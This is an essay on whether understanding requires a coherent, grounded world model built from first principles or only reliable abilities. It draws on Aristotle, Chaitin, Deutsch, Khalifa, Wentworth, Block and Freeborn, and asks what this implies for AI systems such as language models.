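# Whether Understanding Requires a Coherent, Grounded World Model, and Whether AI Could Understand What Humans Cannot

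## What understanding, world models and grounding are

A person who understands something knows facts about it and also sees how its parts depend on one another. Philosophers since Plato and Aristotle have asked what understanding requires. The question now has practical importance because AI systems write essays, suggest diagnoses and prove theorems.

One dispute is whether understanding requires a single coherent model of the world, worked out from basic assumptions and tied to observation, or only the ability to get things right reliably, perhaps with separate local models that don't fit together. The other is whether a machine could understand something that no human mind can. People often treat these as one question, but an answer to one doesn't settle the other. Someone could set the strictest possible standard and still expect machines to meet it and surpass people, or could accept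 any reliable ability as understanding and doubt that anything is beyond a human with enough time and paper. The standard does determine what would count as evidence of superhuman understanding. Suppose a machine forecast earthquakes that no seismologist could forecast, and nobody could find anything like a theory of earthquakes inside it. Someone who equates understanding with ability would accept this as a superhuman case, but someone who requires a model would need more evidence.

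The standard matters outside philosophy too. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) describe a doctor who consults an AI system about a perplexing patient and gets an intriguing diagnosis. The system's 95% score on a medical benchmark (a standard set of test questions) is of limited help to her, since a system can score well by picking up superficial cues. She could check how it did on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on what disease the patient has, which is what she is trying to find out. Queloz and Beckmann argue that she therefore needs to know whether the system has grasped how the disease's causes, symptoms and treatments are related.

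### Understanding and knowledge

A person can know a single fact in isolation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) contrasts knowledge with understanding using the example of someone who knows that it is raining just by opening her eyes, but has no idea why it rains or when it will stop. Understanding seems to require more. Hannon, in *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding*, discusses an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard in which a house burns down because of faulty wiring, and the father tells his young son so. The boy now knows why the house burned down, but he has no conception of how wiring could start a fire, so it would be odd to say that he understands why it burned down.

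Not everyone accepts the lesson. Aristotle held that understanding why something happens is simply knowing its cause, and many philosophers of science still hold some version of this. The philosopher Stephen Grimm denies that the boy even knows why the house burned down. He also worries about setting the bar for understanding too high, since a cook seems to understand why her eyes are watering (she is chopping onions) without knowing any of the chemistry. Hannon seems right that the example shows, at best, that one type of understanding differs from one type of knowledge, the kind a person gets from being told "this happened because of that". Understanding could still be another kind of knowledge, such as know-how.

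The boy and the cook are cases of understanding why something is so. Understanding a whole subject, such as chemistry or the American Civil War, involves a large body of information and how its parts depend on each other. Someone can understand why bread rises but understand very little chemistry. The claim that understanding requires a single coherent model is much more plausible for subjects than for single events, since people can understand why a coffee cup spilled without a theory of the world.

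The usual word for what the boy lacks is "grasping", a metaphor that philosophers have struggled to explain in literal terms. Some explain it as seeing how pieces of information fit together and support one another. Others explain it as a set of abilities, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives Alison Hills's list of six. On Hills's list, someone who grasps why the house burned down can follow another person's explanation and give one in her own words. She can conclude from the wiring that a fire was likely, and given the fire, she can name the wiring as its cause. She can also do both for a similar case, such as an overloaded socket in another building. The boy would fail at most of this. Michael Strevens, a philosopher of science, declines to define grasping and thinks that a philosophical account of it "would be an extraordinary thing".

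Abilities like these come in degrees, and so does understanding. Daniel Wilkenfeld would say that a student understands history when she is in an introductory class, but not when she is among a panel of experts. J. Adam Carter would instead credit her with less understanding among the experts, rather than none. That seems closer to how people talk, and it suggests that it is better to ask how much a machine understands, and of what, than whether it understands.

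### Whether understanding has to be true

Most philosophers agree that someone who wrongly blames an arsonist for a house fire does not understand why the house burned down, even if their explanation is coherent. It is harder to say how accurate someone's beliefs must be for them to understand a whole subject, because even experts have some false beliefs and also reason with assumptions they know are false. Physicists, for example, sometimes assume that a plane has no friction, or that gas molecules take up no space and never attract one another. Philosophers call these deliberate simplifications idealisations.

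Catherine Elgin concludes that a theory can provide some understanding even if one of its central claims is false. Copernicus's theory made the central claim that the Earth travels round the Sun in a circle, which is false, yet the theory was a major advance in understanding on the one it replaced. Linda Zagzebski goes further and argues that a falsehood can sometimes give people more understanding than the truth. For most purposes, she thinks, this is so of the rule that an object falling in a vacuum gains 32 feet per second of speed every second, which ignores the pull of everything except the Earth but is vastly simpler than the truth. Jonathan Kvanvig takes a middle position, allowing false beliefs at the edges of a subject but not at its centre.

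Those who hold that understanding requires truth have a good reply about idealisations. A chemist who uses the ideal gas law doesn't believe that ideal gases exist. She uses the law to reach conclusions about real gases, and only those conclusions have to be true, or nearly so. Strevens explains that this works because the long-range forces between molecules matter so little to the behaviour in question that nothing is lost by setting them to zero, and doing so shows that they don't matter. The reply is less helpful for Copernicus, who really did believe that the planets move in circles. It seems better to say that he had a partial understanding. We shouldn't drop the truth requirement altogether, because a sufficiently consistent delusion would then count as understanding.

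Hannon argues that idealisations, or simplified models, help people because human minds are limited and the full truth would get in their way. If that is right, a mind with fewer limits might need fewer idealisations, and its understanding could be quite unlike what physics textbooks contain.

### The other terms

A *world model* is an internal representation whose structure matches some part of the world and which can be used to predict or plan. A world model of an epidemic would represent who lives near whom and who can infect whom, so it could be used to predict where the disease will spread next. This example is adapted from *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists. The review leaves open how accurate and coherent such a model must be to support deep understanding, and whether it must connect to more general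 knowledge.

*Coherence* is the degree to which beliefs, or the parts of a model, are consistent and support one another. A diagnosis of pneumonia coheres with a fever, a cough and a shadow on the X-ray, but fits poorly with a report that the lungs are clear.

*Grounding* is the connection that makes a symbol or internal state be about something in the world. When an image classifier labels a picture "class 949", the label means "strawberry" because the people who sorted its training pictures used that number for strawberries.

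*First principles* are the basic assumptions of a subject, from which its other claims follow. Newton's laws are first principles in astronomy, since one can derive Kepler's laws of planetary motion from them.

A system can have coherence, grounding or competence without having all three. For example, the map in a fantasy novel may be coherent without corresponding to any real place, and a single thermometer reading has a firm connection to the world but provides no explanation. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) examines whether the three align closely enough in AI systems to justify crediting those systems with understanding.

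Most of the systems in dispute are *language models*, which are AI systems that learn to predict text. Developers usually train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks. A language model turns its input into lists of numbers, passes them through many layers of calculation, and produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Queloz and Beckmann accept this description but think it won't help the doctor, because it is just as accurate when the diagnosis is ludicrous as when it is right. *Scaling* means improving a language model by increasing its size, its training data or the computation it uses.

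In mathematics, a *formal proof* spells out every step, including those an ordinary textbook would skip, so that a computer can check each one. *Lean* is a programming language and proof checker that people, and now AI systems, use to write and verify formal proofs.

### A table and an equation

Chen and colleagues imagine two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP is a table of observed times and distances. EQUATION computes d = 0.5 × g × t², where d is the distance, t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the ground. For two seconds it gives 0.5 × 9.8 × 4, or 19.6 metres. The formula leaves out air resistance, so it can be less accurate than the table for times the table covers. On the imagined test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%.

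The paper's two fictional scientists, Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode, agree on every fact about the table and the equation, but they could disagree about which understands falling bodies better. Dr Benchmark could argue for the table, on the ground that test performance is at least part of what understanding is. Dr Decode could argue for the equation, on the ground that understanding depends on capturing something about how the data came about, and that a test score is only indirect evidence of understanding.

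Dr Decode seems right. The equation represents how distance depends on time, so that doubling the time quadruples the distance. The table's numbers may roughly fit that pattern, but nothing in the table represents it. If nobody measured the fall at 2.5 seconds, the table has no entry for it, while the equation gives about 30.6 metres. With the Moon's value for g, roughly 1.6, the equation also covers falls on the Moon, where there is no air resistance to make its predictions less accurate.

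Chen and colleagues use the case to separate two core accounts. On a *model-based account*, understanding means having the right internal representation, so EQUATION is the clear winner. Defenders of this account still have to say which internal properties count and how to check for them. They also have to address the case of someone whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who keeps misapplying it, since few people would call that understanding.

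On an *ability-based account*, understanding is the ability to do certain things, such as answer new questions correctly. This account needn't favour Dr Benchmark's side, though it seems to. If new questions are what count, the table fails on the 2.5-second question, and EQUATION wins again without anyone looking inside it. So the seven-point gap matters much less than it first seems to. The harder problem is how far to extrapolate from a system's performance. A system that does well on falls in a vacuum might understand falling objects in general, or only medium-sized objects in a vacuum. More tests narrow this down but never cover every case, which is one reason researchers also look inside systems.

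Either account can add further requirements, such as the right causal history. Suppose an AI therapist has learned about a patient, Alex, over many sessions. It has never met another patient, Alex B., who is so similar that sessions with her would have left the system in exactly the same internal state. Anyone who thinks the system understands Alex but not Alex B. is counting history as well as models and abilities. History could even favour the table over the equation. If the table's entries come from real measurements, they reflect the effects of real air, whereas the equation's origins are unspecified in the example. But this advantage would be limited to some falls under some conditions, and would hardly extend to gravity.

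*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that people in the wider debate often disagree less about the evidence than about what understanding requires. Even if they agreed on a definition, someone would still have to find out what a given system has inside it and what it can do.

### Whether understanding needs consciousness

The other possible requirement is conscious experience. In *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, Bourget (2015) argues that grasping is a matter of experience. He learned at school that the Sun has about 1,300,000 times the volume of the Earth, but he grasped this better when he came across a comparison of the two to a basketball and an apple seed. The rival view explains grasping by the inferences a person can draw. Bourget objects that he can draw any number of inferences from the Sun's volume in cubic kilometres without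 really grasping how big it is.

By contrast, the philosopher of science Henk de Regt argues that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. He and his collaborators are exploring a benchmark for degrees of understanding that would apply to both humans and machines, according to the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 225 Henk De Regt*. *Understanding without Consciousness* (Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi, 2026) also denies that understanding requires consciousness, and distinguishes the structure of meaning from conscious access to it. Chen and colleagues raise the intermediate possibility that understanding love consists in having an adequate internal model of it, but that only someone who has felt love can build that model.

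Bourget's examples show that picturing a thing can add something. His harder case is a student who has checked every line of a proof but can't see how the conclusion follows, until suddenly she can. But that moment usually brings new abilities, such as saying which step would fail without a given assumption, and those abilities may be what matters. The case for requiring experience is strongest when what is to be understood is itself an experience, like grief.

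## The view that understanding is one coherent model built from first principles and observation

On the most demanding model-based account, someone understands a subject only if she has an internal model of it that is consistent throughout, derives its claims from a few basic principles, and is open to correction by observation. Newton's physics is the standard example. A person who has mastered it has a model of bodies and the forces between them, not just a list of the planets' past positions. Her beliefs about the tides and the planets are consistent with each other, and she can derive both from the laws of motion and gravitation. Observations can also count against the theory, as those of Mercury's orbit eventually did.

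An account can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. A harbour's tide table fits observation well but doesn't derive its figures from first principles. A conspiracy theory may be consistent and derive everything from one principle, while its believers explain away any evidence against it.

The best argument for wanting all four together is that they help in unfamiliar situations. Someone with Newton's laws can work out the tides on a planet nobody has visited. If her prediction fails, she knows that at least one of a few assumptions is wrong and that the mistake probably affects her other predictions. Someone with a thousand separate rules of thumb has no rule for the new planet, and when one of her rules fails, she learns nothing about the other 999. The two may be equally accurate today, but the Newtonian can extend and correct her beliefs much more easily.

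### Derivation from first principles

Aristotle, in *Posterior Analytics*, gave the classic account of understanding as derivation. His subject is a state he called *episteme*. Translators have tried "science", "knowledge" and "understanding", all of them imperfect according to Salmieri, Bronstein and colleagues (2013), in *Episteme, demonstration, and explanation*. Morison (2019) prefers "understanding", and the definition suggests why. A person has *episteme* of a fact when she knows its cause and knows that the fact could not be otherwise. She reaches this state through a demonstration, which is a proof from premises that are true, need no proof themselves and give the cause of the conclusion. A doctor may know that circular wounds heal slowly, in Aristotle's example, but the geometer knows why. (Presumably the reason is that wounds heal from the edge, and a circle has the shortest edge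 for its area.)

Another of Aristotle's examples concerns whether understanding can come in pieces. Suppose someone gives three separate proofs that a triangle's angles add up to two right angles, one each for equilateral, isosceles and scalene triangles. There are no other kinds, so she is right about every triangle. Aristotle still denies that she knows this of triangles as such, because she hasn't seen that the result doesn't depend on the lengths of the sides. He adds that mathematicians once made the same mistake. They proved separately for numbers, lines, solids and durations that if a is to b as c is to d, then a is to c as b is to d, because they had no word for what these things have in common.

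If every demonstration needs premises, and those premises must be demonstrated too, the chain never ends. Some of Aristotle's opponents concluded that nobody can have *episteme* at all, and others thought that proofs could run in a circle. Aristotle replied that a circular proof shows only that if A is true then A is true, and that anything can be proved this way. He thought people must grasp first principles through perception instead. Repeated perceptions leave memories, many memories of the same thing make up experience, and from experience the mind arrives at something general. He compared this to an army in flight, where one soldier stops and makes a stand, then another, until the formation is restored.

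The account is too strict. It requires that the fact being understood could not be otherwise, but hardly anything in history had to happen, so this condition would rule out understanding the American Civil War. Later versions mostly drop the condition, along with the idea that first principles are certain, but keep the idea that a few principles should explain a great deal.

### Compression

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin (2002) made that idea measurable in *On the intelligibility of the universe*. He argues that comprehension is compression, which means explaining many facts from few assumptions. He treats a theory as a computer program that calculates observations, and defines the complexity of a set of data x, written K(x), as the length of the shortest program that outputs x.

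Suppose x is a string of a million digits that alternate between 0 and 1. A one-line program can print it, so K(x) is tiny. If x instead records a million tosses of a fair coin, then almost certainly no program much shorter than the record can reproduce it. A theory of the tosses would just repeat the list and would not improve anyone's understanding. Chaitin traces the point to Leibniz, who saw in 1686 that some rule will fit any world if the rule can be arbitrarily complicated. Finding a rule that fits is therefore impressive only if the rule is simple.

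This measure does not include how long the program takes to run. Chaitin points out that the basic laws of physics could be very simple even if the path from them to everyday experience is enormously long. That helps the demanding view, because nobody derives the weather from particle physics. But a derivation that no one can carry out does little to help someone understand a thunderstorm.

The Bactra Review's *The Computational Beauty of Nature* objects instead that Chaitin's idea of a description is too narrow. The measure he uses comes from the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who wanted to describe randomness. A physicist who understands a gas can explain why heating it raises its pressure, and she doesn't need a program that reproduces the position of every molecule to do so.

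In *The Theory of Everything*, the opening chapter of *The Fabric of Reality*, the physicist David Deutsch denies that compression is understanding. He imagines memorising a formula that gives every planetary position in the astronomical archives. The formula also covers infinitely many cases that the archives don't, and may be more accurate, since the archives contain errors of observation. Yet he thinks it expresses no more understanding than the archives do, because it doesn't explain why the planets move that way. This standard goes too far, because it would make the equation for falling bodies no better than the table, even though the equation captures the pattern of the fall without explaining why things fall.

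Deutsch has a better argument against equating understanding with prediction. Suppose an alien visitor gives humanity an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of any experiment but never explains anything. Engineers describe a spaceship to it, and it predicts that the ship will explode on takeoff. This saves them a test flight, but they still have to work out what would cause the explosion and what to change. If the oracle were fast enough, they could perhaps try millions of designs blindly until one worked, but they wouldn't understand the resulting spaceship. The example is about what people gain from the oracle, and it leaves open whether something inside it understands spaceships.

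### Explanations that are hard to vary

In his 2009 talk *A new way to explain explanation*, Deutsch says that a good explanation is hard to vary, a quality he thinks a formula may lack. He means that nobody can easily change the explanation's details while it still accounts for the same facts. His example of a bad explanation is the Greek myth of the seasons. Hades, god of the underworld, kidnaps Persephone, the goddess of spring, and lets her go on condition that she comes back regularly. Each year when she returns to him, her mother Demeter is so sad that she makes the earth cold and barren.

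The Greek myth that Demeter's sadness causes winter is testable, because it implies that winter comes everywhere at once, which a trip to Australia would have refuted. But the Greeks could easily have repaired it by saying that Demeter drives the heat away from herself into the other hemisphere. They could also have said that Persephone escaped and comes back every spring to cool the underworld in revenge, which pushes hot air up to the surface and makes summer, and this story would fit the seasons just as well.

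The modern explanation of the seasons is that the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans towards the Sun for half the year and away from it for the other half. People know independently that a surface gets less heat when it tilts away from the source, and that the axis of a spinning sphere keeps pointing the same way. If both hemispheres had summer at the same time, no small change could have made the theory fit.

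Being hard to vary is different from being simple. As a commenter points out in the forum thread *David Deutsch: A new way to explain explanation*, "everyone just acts in his own interest" is about as simple as a theory can be. But it is a bad explanation by Deutsch's standard, because someone can stretch it to fit any action. A bad explanation needn't be false. In *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory*, Deutsch (2015) says that the quality of an explanation depends on how it relates to the facts it is meant to explain and to what else people know at the time. The standard is therefore a matter of judgement and has no equivalent of K(x).

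Deutsch also disagrees with Aristotle about where principles come from. He thinks that scientific knowledge begins as guesses, which people then test by observation, and that nobody could have derived it from observation. For example, no one has ever seen a nuclear reaction inside a star. Einstein held much the same view and, in a passage Chaitin quotes, called the basis of physics a "free invention". If they are right, a model "built from observation" can only mean one that observation could overturn. Such a model still satisfies the demanding view, which requires that the world can correct the model, however someone first thought of it.

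### Coherence among beliefs

The tilt theory is hard to vary largely because it connects with many other things people believe. Catherine Elgin and Jonathan Kvanvig both think such connections are central to understanding. Elgin holds that a single claim gets its standing from "a suitably unified, integrated, coherent body of information". Kvanvig says that to understand is to grasp how the items in a large body of information explain and support one another.

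Kvanvig gives these connections a lot of weight. He imagines a reader whose history book is full of mistakes about the Comanche. By extraordinary luck, her dyslexia turns every mistake into a truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kvanvig thinks this reader could understand the subject, since her beliefs are true and she has fitted them together sensibly. Duncan Pritchard and others find it implausible that anyone could come to understand the world through that sort of luck. Those who hold the demanding view should agree with Pritchard, because nothing about the Comanche influenced her beliefs.

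In *Must Understanding Be Coherent?*, the philosopher Kareem Khalifa argues that coherence has little to do with understanding. He accepts that people who grasp more connections tend to understand better, but he thinks this is because their beliefs more closely resemble scientific knowledge. Scientists consider the plausible explanations, compare them against the evidence and believe the one it best supports, and they try to do this in a way that couldn't easily have led them to a false belief. Anyone who does this will end up with connected beliefs as a by-product.

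His main example is peptic ulcers. Into the 1970s, medical scientists held that excess stomach acid caused them, and assumed that bacteria could not survive in the stomach. This theory was coherent and fitted the fact that antacids relieved the symptoms, but it was wrong. In the 1980s the Australian physicians Robin Warren and Barry Marshall found bacteria in stomach samples from people with gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach. The bacteria survived by burrowing under the stomach's mucous layer and neutralising the acid around them. Antibiotics cured ulcers, which antacids had never done.

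Khalifa then compares two people who both correctly believe that bacteria cause ulcers. Andy has asked a huge number of independent experts, who all agree, but he doesn't know what their evidence is. Betty has asked nobody, but she has studied a few experiments closely enough to see why they favour bacteria over the alternatives. Andy has far more beliefs that support his conclusion, yet Betty understands ulcers better. A third person, Charlie, hears from many bogus experts that a particular experiment proves the bacterial theory. They all made the experiment up, and by chance they made up the same one. Charlie's beliefs fit together well, but he too understands less than Betty.

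These cases are a problem for anyone who measures coherence by counting supporting beliefs. They are less of a problem for Kvanvig, who can reply that Andy's experts give him no explanatory connections about ulcers, and that Charlie's evidence is false. But that reply depends largely on truth and explanation rather than coherence. Khalifa argues that if a coherence requirement is already part of how scientists evaluate explanations, it adds nothing to his account, and if it isn't, there is no reason to think that understanding needs it.

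### What only a global check reveals

The case for consistency is stronger than this debate suggests. Although a set of beliefs can be consistent and still false, as the acid theory was, an inconsistent set must contain at least one false belief. Sometimes people can find the inconsistency only by looking at the whole set.

Suppose three travellers are helping to draw a flat map on which north is up. One reports that town A is north of town B. Another reports that B is north of C, and the last that C is north of A. Any two of these reports fit together:

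| Reports taken together | A map that fits them, from north to south |
|---|---|
| A is north of B, and B is north of C | A, B, C |
| B is north of C, and C is north of A | B, C, A |
| C is north of A, and A is north of B | C, A, B |

No map fits all three reports. If y stands for how far north a town is, the travellers reported that y(A) > y(B), y(B) > y(C) and y(C) > y(A), which together imply that y(A) is greater than itself. With a loop of 100 towns the problem is much harder to spot, because any 99 of the reports are consistent. Only a check of all 100 together shows that at least one traveller made a mistake, and it doesn't show which one.

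It can also reveal a false assumption when all the claims are true. Going the shorter way round, Tokyo is east of London, Los Angeles is east of Tokyo, and London is east of Los Angeles. Again, any two of these claims fit on a flat map but all three do not, this time because the Earth is not flat. A person who never considered the claims together could go on using each of them successfully and never have a reason to question the assumption that the Earth is flat.

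Elgin's point that a theory with a false central claim can still provide understanding raises the question of how much consistency to require. An engineer might treat water as a continuous fluid when she designs a pipe and as separate molecules when she explains how ink spreads through water. Taken literally, these assumptions contradict each other, but she knows that the continuous fluid is a simplification and when it is safe to use. A defender of the demanding view can say that this knowledge is part of her model, and that the model as a whole is consistent. This reply seems fair for the engineer. It works less well for someone who switches between incompatible assumptions out of habit and couldn't say why each one works where it does.

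### Wentworth's bag of map pieces

In November 2025 the AI researcher John Wentworth, in *Insofar As I Think LLMs "Don't Really Understand Things"*, used a map to explain what language models seem to lack. He imagines taking pictures of many small pieces of a world map, such as the area around Rhode Island or a patch of the Pacific, and putting them in a bag, after which everyone forgets the original map. A smart human-like mind, he suggests, would put the pictures together into one big map, while a language model just has the bag. It can sometimes chain three or four pictures together to answer a question, but it fails when the answer depends on too many. It would never look at the whole map and think of continental drift, or notice if the pieces couldn't all fit together.

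Wentworth's evidence comes mostly from asking language models for mathematical proofs. A model would define a symbol one way and later in the proof assume something incompatible with that definition. When he writes a proof himself, he ideally starts with an intuitive picture of why the result is true and then translates it into mathematics. Parts of a proof that come from one picture should agree with each other, so he takes contradictions between them as strong evidence that there was no single picture behind the proof.

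Wentworth was putting the sceptic's case, and he records several doubts about it. He sensed that something was missing before he had explanations for it, and he says that sense would remain even if the explanations were all wrong. He also grants that language models build larger consistent chunks as developers scale them up. He calls this a "pretty decent argument" that they might end up working like human minds, though the rate of improvement looks painfully slow to him. Arguing as the sceptic, he replies that people notice and fix inconsistencies as they go, without needing a brain three times the size, but he isn't very confident of that either.

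Some commenters on the post thought he was flattering humans, who often contradict themselves too. One pointed out that millions of people must have looked at decent maps of the world without thinking of continental drift. Another noted that users constantly restart language models, and that a person who had the same debate a hundred times and forgot it each time would look pretty shallow too.

A symbol that changes meaning halfway through is good evidence that this proof didn't come from one clear picture. It is much weaker evidence of a general difference between bags and maps. If the consistent chunks keep growing, a map is just a very large chunk, and the difference is one of degree. To support a general difference, there must be some reason to think that the growth will stop or will continue to require too many resources, and the post offers only an impression. The argument is also about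 the models of 2025, before AI systems produced the long computer-checked proofs of 2026.

One commenter suggested a more direct test, in which a language model gets the sentences of two proofs shuffled together and has to sort them back into the original proofs. Because the proofs use the same variable names, many of the sentences would fit either one when read alone, so the model would have to keep track of how each proof works as a whole. The commenter asked whether Wentworth expected progress on this task to be unusually slow compared with other tasks of similar length, a prediction that would at least make his claim falsifiable.

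### Whether an accurate model is enough

*Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) argues that even if a machine had a single accurate model with no contradictions, this wouldn't amount to human-level understanding. The paper disputes the idea that a system understands because it has a world model, defined as an internal representation that tracks objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. It doesn't claim that AI systems can't understand.

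The first case comes from Douglas Hofstadter, who imagined a computer made of dominoes that spring back up after they fall. To find out whether 641 is prime, someone sets up a row of 641 dominoes and tips over the first. The falling dominoes set off loops that test whether various smaller numbers divide 641. If one does, a signal runs down a track called the divisor stretch. Since 641 is prime, that never happens, and a particular domino on the track stays standing. Using a world model that tracks each domino, one could explain that it stays standing because none of its neighbours fell, and that none of their neighbours did either, all the way back to the start. This explanation is accurate but leaves out the important reason, which is that 641 is prime.

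Gupta and Pruthi discuss the obvious reply that the model could include "641 is prime" as one of its states, connected to the states of the dominoes. They answer that if a world model can contain any abstraction, then no failure of understanding could count against the theory, because its defenders could always add another state. The theory would then be circular, since it would define understanding as having a model that already includes understanding.

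The reply is stronger than they allow. Researchers can test whether a given system represents primality and uses it. If it does, it should predict that the domino will also stay up for 643 and fall for 637, which is 7 × 91, without following every domino in between. If it can't, the claim that it represents and uses primality is false. Aristotle's account also covers the dominoes. Someone who traces the falling pattern for 641, and then again for 643, is like the person who proves her theorem separately for each kind of triangle. She doesn't yet know that the domino stays up for primes as such. So the case shows that simulating every part of a thing can fall short of understanding it, but the older form of the demanding view already required more than a simulation.

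Another case is Niels Bohr's 1913 theory of the atom, in which electrons move only in certain fixed orbits and jump between them. Bohr proposed this because heated elements give off light at a few sharp frequencies, where classical physics predicted a continuous spread. In his theory, each frequency corresponds to the energy an atom loses when an electron drops from one orbit to another. Gupta and Pruthi follow Karl Popper in holding that someone who can picture the orbits, but doesn't know what problem they were meant to solve, doesn't understand the theory as a solution to that problem. That is true, but understanding a theory is different from understanding atoms. Physicists have since replaced Bohr's theory, and a student could understand atoms better than he did without knowing why he proposed it.

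Their mathematical case is harder to answer. Henri Poincaré observed that most people who have checked every step of a proof still want to know why the steps come in that order. Gupta and Pruthi illustrate this with Don Zagier's one-sentence proof that every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares, as 13 is 9 + 4. The proof takes all the triples of positive whole numbers (x, y, z) for which x² + 4yz equals the prime. For 13, these are (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). A strange-looking rule, which in some cases turns (x, y, z) into (x + 2z, z, y − x − z), pairs off the triples and always leaves exactly one over, so the number of triples must be odd. Swapping y and z also pairs them off, and because their number is odd, at least one must again be left over. A triple is left over from this second pairing only if its y and z are equal. For 13 it is (3,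 1, 1), which gives 3² + 4 × 1 × 1, or 9 + 4.

Many mathematicians can verify this easily and still feel that they don't understand it, mainly because the rule seems to come from nowhere. A model that tracked the proof line by line would be in the same position. Drawing on a list of abilities from the philosopher Jeremy Avigad, Gupta and Pruthi say that it couldn't pick out the key step from the routine ones, explain why anyone would think of using those triples, or give an overview of the strategy. Someone could try to add these abilities to the model as further states, as with primality, but it is hard to say what those states would be, except whatever enables a person to do these things.

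## The view that understanding is an ability, which can come in pieces

On an ability-based account, understanding Zagier's proof consists in being able to do things like pick out its key step, so nobody has to say which internal states let a mathematician do them. Chen and colleagues trace this approach partly to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who thought the meaning of a word is its use. Others extended his idea to understanding. On their view, someone understands the word "bottle" when she can use it properly in different situations, whatever is going on in her head.

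### Asking what would have happened

Suppose a mechanic tells a driver that her car won't start because the battery is flat. The philosopher James Woodward holds that understanding a connection like this means being able to say what would have happened if things had been different. Someone who understands the fault knows that the car would have started if the driver had switched off the headlights last night, and that filling the tank or painting the car blue would have made no difference.

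Alison Hills's six abilities overlap with this but also include following and giving explanations. The boy in the burned house lacked most of them. Hills developed her list while writing about moral advice. If a trustworthy friend tells someone that eating meat is wrong, she may come to know that it is wrong, but she can't explain why and doesn't know whether the same is true of eating oysters. Requiring people to explain things in their own words seems too strict in general, though. Some mechanics can diagnose any engine but are very bad at explaining how, and it would be odd to say that they don't understand engines.

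Neither test requires one big model. The driver may have good answers about the battery and none about the gearbox, and then she understands only the battery. A doctor might treat hearts by one set of rules and kidneys by another without connecting them. On the demanding view, that separation is a defect in itself. On an ability-based account, it is a defect only if it leaves the doctor unable to answer some question, such as what a new heart drug will do to a patient's kidneys. An ability-based account therefore still includes much of what makes coherence valuable on the demanding view, as the ability to answer questions that involve more than one piece.

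### Block's table machine

If understanding is only giving the right answers, a big enough table of answers would understand everything. The philosopher Ned Block made this objection in 1981. He imagined programmers who write out every sensible typed conversation up to, say, an hour long, and store them all in a machine. Each time a person types something, the machine finds a conversation that starts with everything typed so far and replies with the next line. For an hour it would answer Woodward's questions, and give the explanations Hills asks for, as well as its programmers could. But all it does is look things up, and Block concluded that any intelligence it shows belongs to the programmers.

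The usual reply is that nobody could build such a table. If only ten words could sensibly come next at each point in a conversation, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ sensible conversations of 100 words, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The table would also run out after an hour, whereas someone who understands cars can answer new questions about them for as long as people keep asking.

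Block knew that the machine was impractical, but his argument required only that it be conceivable. If a conceivable machine could give all the answers without understanding anything, then understanding can't just be giving the answers. That argument seems right, but the machine's impracticality does show that a real system which handles open-ended questions well must be doing something other than looking up the answers. Ability is therefore good evidence of understanding, even if it is a poor definition of it.

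Answering questions well is good evidence of understanding only when the questions really are open-ended. Chen and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A developer who trains a system on questions very similar to those in a benchmark may have built a small part of Block's table, and a part that small fits easily on a computer.

### Freeborn's account

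An obvious fix is to require that the abilities come from a model, while leaving open how unified the model must be. Freeborn's *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) proposes such an account, which is deliberately undemanding so that it can apply to people, animals, machines and even organisations.

One of his examples is a physics student with a sample of barium-137m, a radioactive substance, who wants to know how many nuclei will be left after a given time. She needs an adequate internal model, meaning one that is good enough for this purpose and tracks a real regularity. Her model is the rule that the rate of decay is proportional to the number of nuclei left. (This is an idealisation, since each nucleus decays at random.)

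She also needs stable *bridge principles*, which connect the parts of the model to parts of the world. In her equation, t stands for the time on the laboratory clock and N for the number of nuclei, and she gets the rate from a separate measurement.

Finally, she must be able to derive reliable predictions from the model. Half of any sample of barium-137m decays in about two and a half minutes, so she can work out that about a quarter will be left after five minutes.

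For a machine, the bridge principles include the steps that encode the world as input and interpret the output as a claim about the world. Freeborn counts these steps as part of the system only if the designers fix them in advance and the system carries them out automatically. Without this restriction, a clever enough interpreter could find a model of anything in any set of numbers.

One of Freeborn's own examples is hard to reconcile with this rule. He trained a neural network, a program whose many adjustable numbers are tuned by training, on 262,144 points in and around a doughnut shape. The surface it learned correctly had exactly one hole, although nothing in the training data referred to holes. But a separate program draws the surface and counts the hole, and Freeborn treats the drawing step as part of the system in one place and as the investigator's tool in another. If it is only a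 tool, the network itself produces no claim about holes, so by his conditions the network doesn't understand that a doughnut has one.

### How the account counts compression

Freeborn uses compression to distinguish a model from a table. Like Chaitin, he thinks that a real pattern must allow a shorter description than a list of the data, but he splits the description into two parts. L(H) is the length of the hypothesis, and L(D | H) is the length of whatever else someone needs to recover the data once she has the hypothesis. If L(D) is the length of the plain list, the hypothesis achieves real compression only if

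L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D).

Suppose a weather station has recorded 1,000 daily temperatures, and each takes 10 bits (binary digits) to write down, so L(D) is 10,000 bits. A formula for the yearly rise and fall might take 200 bits. If its predictions are usually close, correcting them might take only 4 bits a day, bringing the total to 4,200 bits. A system that memorised the temperatures would need all 10,000 bits for its "hypothesis" and would save nothing. After another 1,000 days, its hypothesis would be twice as long, while the formula would still take 200 bits.

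The split also helps answer the earlier objection about the physicist and the gas. Her law relating heat to pressure is the hypothesis, and the positions of the molecules are part of the remainder, which she can ignore.

Compression isn't sufficient, because a system can compress the wrong thing. An image classifier might learn that pictures with grass show cows, which summarises its training pictures well but fails for a cow on a beach. Freeborn therefore adds a robustness test, which requires the system's predictions to stay roughly the same when features that don't matter to the question, such as the background, change.

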